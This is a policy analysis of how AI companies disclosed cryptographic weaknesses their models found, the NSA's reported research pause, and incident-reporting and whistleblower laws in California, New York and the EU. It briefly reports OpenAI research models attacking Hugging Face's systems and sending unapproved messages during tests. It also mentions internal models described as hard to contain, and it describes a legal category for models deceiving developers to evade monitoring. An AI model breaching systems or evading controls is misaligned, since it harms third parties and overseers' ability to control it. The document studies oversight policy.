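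Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing", partly because people mixed up two sets of results. On 30 November Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found them interesting but no threat to anything in use. OpenAI and Anthropic say their secret findings are unrelated to those papers and do not affect the new standards.

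### What stayed secret

The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", while stressing the need to move quickly. At least one other company knew something. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that his company "were briefed". Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, understands that the outsiders who know the details have promised to keep them secret. He adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian,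 2026) that they risk losing access to further information if they talk.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding their "exact discovery timelines". So outsiders can't tell how long researchers took to recognise the problem, when the chief executives heard, or how long the companies then took to call the government. The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach showed how much can go wrong in those intervals.

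The dates could help a rival work out which model made the discovery, so there may be good reasons to hide them. But each company could still publish how many days each step took. That would let outsiders judge whether "promptly" meant two days or two months, and it would reveal nothing about the mathematics.

The joint statement contains nothing about either company's escalation procedure. None of Anthropic's four capability thresholds covers hacking. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds do, but they concern a model's ability to attack computer systems, and turning a mathematical weakness into a working attack may take much more work. Both companies seem to have been right to go to the government, but their published rules did not clearly require it.

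### How serious the threat is

The official statements of 2 December appear to conflict. The three agencies wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA's separate notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

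The two notices are probably compatible. The NSA was discussing the discoveries together with the existing worry about quantum computers, and it was addressing people who guard secrets that have to last for decades. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. An attack that becomes practical in five years is therefore a serious problem now for a military network, but much less of one for someone buying shoes online. VandeHei's account, in which the companies have not broken encryption but might be able to, also fits both notices.

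The wording still did some damage because "immediate and widespread" leaves open a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a few years off, and officials did not say which they meant. People guessed, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, tried to calm people by calling the change of systems a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. It would have helped to include that in the original announcement.

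The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, could have cleared this up but said little. In a short statement on 3 December, it expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to discuss only the research Anthropic had published.

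### The reported pause

Neither company mentioned a pause in the joint statement. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had stopped as well, in a story Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who said Google's work had come to a near standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

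If the October date is right, Anthropic had probably told the government something by then, at least a month before the public warning. That date would also make it unclear what the pause covers, because Anthropic published its papers on post-quantum mathematics on 30 November. The company may have finished that research earlier, or the NSA may have objected only to work on other kinds of cryptography.

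The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules and has shown them to the companies. Reuters' sources said the rules could require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. As of 7 December, the NSA had not publicly confirmed the pause or the proposals.

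OpenAI's position is unclear. In the joint statement, it warned that American companies were not the only ones doing this research, and cited the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. In a podcast interview released the next day, Sam Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such work is done and "who sees what when". OpenAI might think a pause is unwise and still accept that the government should decide, but it has not said whether that is its view.

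### The same five points as in 2011–2012

The government heard about these weaknesses before anyone published them, a large improvement on how the H5N1 research was handled. In 2011, Ron Fouchier described his H5N1 results at a conference before the government's biosecurity board received the papers. It isn't clear that anyone had a duty to report in 2026 either, and whether any law required it is a separate question. The government may have heard earlier this time largely because a few companies held the findings and did not plan to publish them in a journal.

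Nobody has published a rule for when to make this kind of report. The bird flu experiments at least matched a written list, although no one was assigned to apply it. The NSA's proposed "first look" would create such a rule, but its term "significant findings" is vague. Cryptographers often call a method broken when someone finds any attack better than its designers intended, even one far too slow to use, so one researcher might report every such result while another reports only practical attacks.

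Companies and officials decided in private what to publish. The 2012 biosecurity board had serious flaws, but it published its reasons, so people could argue with them. No comparable panel seems to have taken part in 2026, so the public doesn't know what the options were or whether anyone dissented.

The NSA is also an awkward judge of the question because, like the National Institutes of Health in the bird flu case, it has an interest of its own. It breaks codes, so a weakness that defenders don't know about could be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, though he accepts that only people with access to classified information can say. The NSA pressed people to abandon vulnerable methods, which it would not do if it mainly wanted to exploit them. That is reassuring, but it doesn't replace an independent review.

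The findings stay secret until someone decides to release them. The bird flu papers were already with journals, so officials had to persuade the editors to wait, but here they only had to persuade the companies to keep quiet. The research pause also seems to have no announced end. The flu scientists announced how long their pause would last and what it would cover, so everyone could see when it overran.

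Secrecy has worked better this time partly because most defenders do not need the details. Health officials said in 2012 that they needed to know the genetic changes so they could watch for them in nature, but a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its present system, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. The biosecurity board had wanted to give people the warning without the method, and in cryptography a warning alone can be enough to act on.

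Not knowing which algorithms are affected makes it harder to set priorities. An organisation with thousands of systems cannot replace them all at once, and it may start in the wrong place. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed changes that take important systems offline. Officials cannot give very specific advice without revealing part of the secret. Some experts have already tried to infer the affected algorithms from the methods the NSA flagged in its guidance.

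### How much time secrecy can buy

The argument for withholding the details is that systems take years to change, while an attacker could use a published method immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), US and British cybersecurity authorities aim to complete the wider move by early 2031.

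How much this helps depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose, with an invented number, that there is a 3% chance each month that a hostile group finds the weaknesses independently. The chance that it does so in the seven months to the end of June 2027 is

1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.19.

The cumulative chance rises to about 78% over the 49 months to the start of 2031. On these numbers, secrecy protects fast-moving organisations fairly well but slower ones badly. The calculation assumes the monthly chance stays constant, but it will probably rise as models improve.

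Two companies made discoveries separately, within months of each other, which suggests that the real chance of making one is not tiny. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, others can probably find them too, and if they didn't, there may be more to find. But both companies have stronger models than almost anyone else, so their success is weaker evidence about what a university or a smaller company could do today.

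Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

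The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Each new result is something else to steal. A short pause while a company moves the work onto better-protected systems, as OpenAI did with Astra, would reduce that risk with modest disruption.

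A long pause is harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in cryptography is similar, the pause has used up roughly two thirds of it. A clearance rule could also exclude many of the foreign experts whom American AI companies employ. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Fouchier faced a milder restriction in 2012, when he needed an export licence to publish his paper.

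The pause could also leave the replacement systems less well tested. Governments are urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards, but people can trust them only if capable researchers keep trying to break them. It would be much better to find any serious flaw before the whole internet depends on them. Any restriction should therefore at least exempt testing of the new standards and give researchers a private way to report what they find.

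Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to replace the NSA with NIST as its public voice. Letting the cryptographers disclose everything now would defeat the purpose of withholding the details. But the government could give full access to a small panel of outside cryptographers, including some from other countries, and ask it to publish its view of how serious the weaknesses are, how long the details should stay secret and whether the pause is still worthwhile. The panel could do that without naming an algorithm. It would need a deadline and enough independence to disagree with the NSA in public.

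## Duties to report to governments, and protection for staff who speak up

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses although their own published rules did not clearly require it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025. But none of these laws requires a company to tell a government promptly if it finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and nobody has been harmed.

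### Incidents in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it puts extra duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

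1. someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

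A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

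Only the fourth kind of incident, deception by the model, can occur without harm, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A dangerous test result is therefore not an incident. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to file an incident report when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone outside a test.

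It is less clear whether California law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models attacked another company, but apparently caused no injuries and nowhere near $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agents' unapproved messages counted as deception that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. The duty also covers only models above the 10²⁶ threshold. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

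This definition is narrower than the legislature's stated aim. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that might threaten the public. Under the definition, however, a company can discover such a capability without having an incident to report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers much the same four kinds of incident, so it has the same gap. Its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, the 72 hours start when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion, as it could under Anthropic's 30-day promise.

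The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York might therefore be able to close the gap without a new law.

The fines are small for companies this large. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry these companies more than the fine.

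### The European deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay". Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign it must show they meet the law's requirements by other means. Meta announced that month that it would not sign.

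Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets the deadline by the type of harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline is counted from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

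The Code covers the Hugging Face breach much more clearly than SB 53 does, because its list includes cyberattacks by a model. If the Code applied to the research model involved, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July, five days after its staff connected their tests to the intrusion. But the warnings in May and June would probably not have started the reporting period, since no serious breach had yet occurred.

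In Europe, too, a dangerous capability is not a serious incident, but it should appear in the Model Report, which describes a model's risks and the company's reasons for accepting them. The company must give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The AI Office can allow a short delay if the company supplies an interim version. If the model's abilities later change enough to undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risks, the company must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A near miss can also require an update.

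Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached. These forecasts could give officials months of notice. But the forecasts may be wrong, and a company surprised by a test result before release has no separate duty to report it.

| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Must the company report a dangerous capability if no harm has occurred? |
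|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Not as an incident, unless the model deceived its developer outside a test of that behaviour |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Largely the same as SB 53 |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as an incident, but in the Model Report by the time of release, and in later updates |

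The European Commission's power to demand information, get access to models or recall them was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that ignores its duties there therefore risks losing access to the European market, a much larger penalty than California's.

The Code also addresses a conflict of interest that the companies' own frameworks allow. It recommends that at least one senior executive who does not run research or products monitor how the company manages risk. Anthropic's last announced RSO, Jared Kaplan, is its chief science officer. Anthropic may have given the European role to someone else, and signatories can satisfy the Code in other ways, but separating these roles is sensible for any company.

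### Quarterly summaries of internal use

California and New York also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. This duty is the most likely to bring a dangerous capability to officials' attention before release, because the summaries, unlike incident reports, can cover harms that have not yet happened.

The summaries are due every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the state has to agree to any other schedule. If a company sends a summary on 31 March and finds a dangerous capability on 3 April, its next summary is due on 30 June, 88 days after the finding. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after its first alarming conclusion about the model, so a company on this schedule could release a similar model before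 the state heard about the finding.

It is also unclear what happens to a summary after it arrives. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and to restrict access to the summaries, but does not require it to review the summaries or respond to them. The office can pass incident reports to the federal government, the governor or the legislature. From January 2027, it must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public will not see them.

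SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. A large developer must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for those assessments and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks.

### How OpenAI turned the duties into a procedure

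OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with the laws in California and Europe. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for following California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose own board oversees the risks, is responsible for the EU Code.

OpenAI deliberately defines safety incidents more broadly than the law does. Staff handle anything that fits the internal definition, then check whether the law requires a report. This works well because an engineer who sees something strange does not need to know what counts as a critical safety incident in California. It also means OpenAI may investigate many events it never has to report.

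The order of OpenAI's steps could cause trouble, though. OpenAI writes that it will first decide whether an incident is reportable, then gather information from the investigation and repair work and submit it by the deadline. New York will allow three days, and in July 2026 OpenAI needed longer than that to work out what its models were doing. It would be safer to send a short first report as soon as staff suspect a reportable incident and correct it later, which California and New York explicitly allow.

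Cybersecurity incidents have a separate plan, and some of them may also be reportable. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. A company with two plans needs somebody to check for legal duties under both, whichever team handles the problem first.

The document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. It describes no step for telling a government that an unreleased model has reached a new level of ability. OpenAI considers whether outside contact is "advisable" when no law requires it, but only when responding to an incident.

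SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives some of a company's promises legal force. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for California, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the older *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document has no equivalent promise and allows development to continue when the remaining risk is acceptable. California would probably find it hard to fine OpenAI for breaking the promise to halt, although the law separately bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

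### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord covers internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

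*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule the companies have agreed with the administration. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

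None of these deadlines is for telling the government about a dangerous capability. The Accord could still help warnings reach decision-makers inside a company. An auditor could pick ten alarming test results from the past year and trace who heard about each one, how long it took and what they decided. That would reveal a failure like OpenAI's in May 2026, when an important observation apparently never reached the leaders responsible. But the company hires the auditor, and the published schedule doesn't require the auditor to report to anyone outside the company.

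*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

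### A standing route to government

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper, makes the best-developed proposal for closing the gap. It borrows from the way security researchers privately report software flaws so that someone can fix them before criminals find out. Companies, outside testers and other researchers would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a central government coordinator, which would assess it and pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. For example, a report about hacking might go to the cybersecurity agency and large software makers, and one about biology to health officials.

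The United States already has parts of this system. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. CGTN (2026) says its purpose is to find software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. It would suit a report that a model has found a thousand flaws in browsers, but not a report that a model can help design a weapon. Participation is also voluntary.

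President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

China has worked out in more detail than most countries what to do after a report arrives. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Separate guidelines for companies that provide generative AI set four levels of severity and divide the work into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. But the rules concentrate on harmful content and ordinary security problems, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well, and developers to maintain frontier safety frameworks. Officials could then use a company's capability thresholds to decide when to move from routine monitoring to a higher level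 of alert.

Any central office that receives these reports could leak them. A list of the most dangerous things that AI models can do, and which company has each model, would attract foreign intelligence services. To reduce this risk, the first report could leave out anything that helps an attacker and give only the type of danger, the company's confidence in the finding, who can use the model and what protection is in place. Officials who needed the evidence could ask to see it at the company's offices.

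The administration did not publish the framework for reviewing new models that resulted from the June order. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, and critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework. The government can reasonably keep individual reports secret, but it has much less reason to hide the rules for when companies must report and what officials may do next.

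False alarms seem more manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 240 tests for dangerous capabilities in a year and that in four of them the model really has the ability. The tests catch 90% of the real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The office would then receive

0.9 × 4 + 0.05 × 236 ≈ 15

reports a year, of which about a quarter would be right. A small expert staff could look into 15 reports. The CyberTipline gets tens of millions a year. The number for AI could rise a lot if a vague definition and large fines led nervous companies to report everything, so the trigger needs to be fairly precise and the penalty for an honest mistake should be low.

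The strongest objection to a duty to report is that companies might look less hard for danger, since a manager could avoid government scrutiny by skipping a test. A duty to report therefore works only alongside a duty to test. SB 53 creates a weak duty to test, because a large developer must follow its published framework, including any tests it promises there. The developer can change the framework to promise fewer tests, but it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. Protecting companies that report would also help. The EU Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same principle could apply to reports about capabilities.

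On balance, there is a good case for a standing route for companies to report to governments. The companies' reports on cryptography gave officials time to prepare a public warning, but it would be unwise to rely on every company choosing to report. Sending a brief confidential notice within a few days of a serious finding would be a very small burden on a company.

### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

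If a company decides not to report something, officials may hear about it only from an employee. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

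Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. He added that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from the ban.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism over risks, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish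 staff who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

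### What the law protects now

SB 53 gives some of these employees part of what the letter asked for. It protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and they can make it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

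Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and must brief its officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter, except for any who are accused of wrongdoing. Anthropic's noncompliance channel is similar.

The rules of evidence favour the employee. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues.

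In one way the protection is broader than the company's own duty to report. It covers models below the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer's employee can have legal protection for reporting a danger that the developer itself does not have to report. Other limits are stricter, as some examples show:

| What the employee does | Does SB 53's whistleblower chapter protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General that the company skipped tests its framework promised | Yes |
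| The tester warns a manager that a model poses a specific catastrophic danger | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| The tester gives the same warning to a newspaper | No |
| A salesperson gives the same warning to the Attorney General | No, though California's general whistleblower law may apply if the company broke a law |
| An engineer argues that training more powerful models is too risky | Probably not, without evidence of a specific danger |

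The list of protected recipients leaves out the outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report incidents there. Employees have the clearest protection when they report to the Attorney General.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the press, because an employee who published details of a weapons-related result could cause the harm they feared, while officials can examine those details in private. This argument depends on officials acting on what they learn, but SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a report.

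SB 53 also cannot make executives listen. It might have protected the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests, if they met its conditions, but only from punishment.

New York's RAISE Act seems to have no equivalent chapter. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted a dedicated, anonymous reporting channel at the AI Office, which the Office opened in November 2025. The Code also mentions not retaliating against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities, but only as an example of a sign of a healthy company.

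The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to the authorities or to their managers, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these protections. The bill does not seem to have passed by early December 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

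### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

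The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but it does not establish how many employees share the doubts or whether those doubts are justified. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Most of these doubts would be hard to turn into a protected report, and speaking to Axios would not count as one. An employee who saw a particular model escape its controls could report a specific danger to the Attorney General. But SB 53 offers little protection for opinions about company strategy, such as the belief that the whole programme is moving too fast.

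OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. Anthropic is right about internal use, since models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests.

Keeping the strongest models internal would also reduce what outsiders learn about them. California's transparency reports and Europe's Model Reports are due only when a company releases a model. If a model were never released, the states would still get their confidential summaries, and incident reports if something went badly wrong. The public would depend mostly on what the company chose to publish and on employees willing to talk without legal protection.
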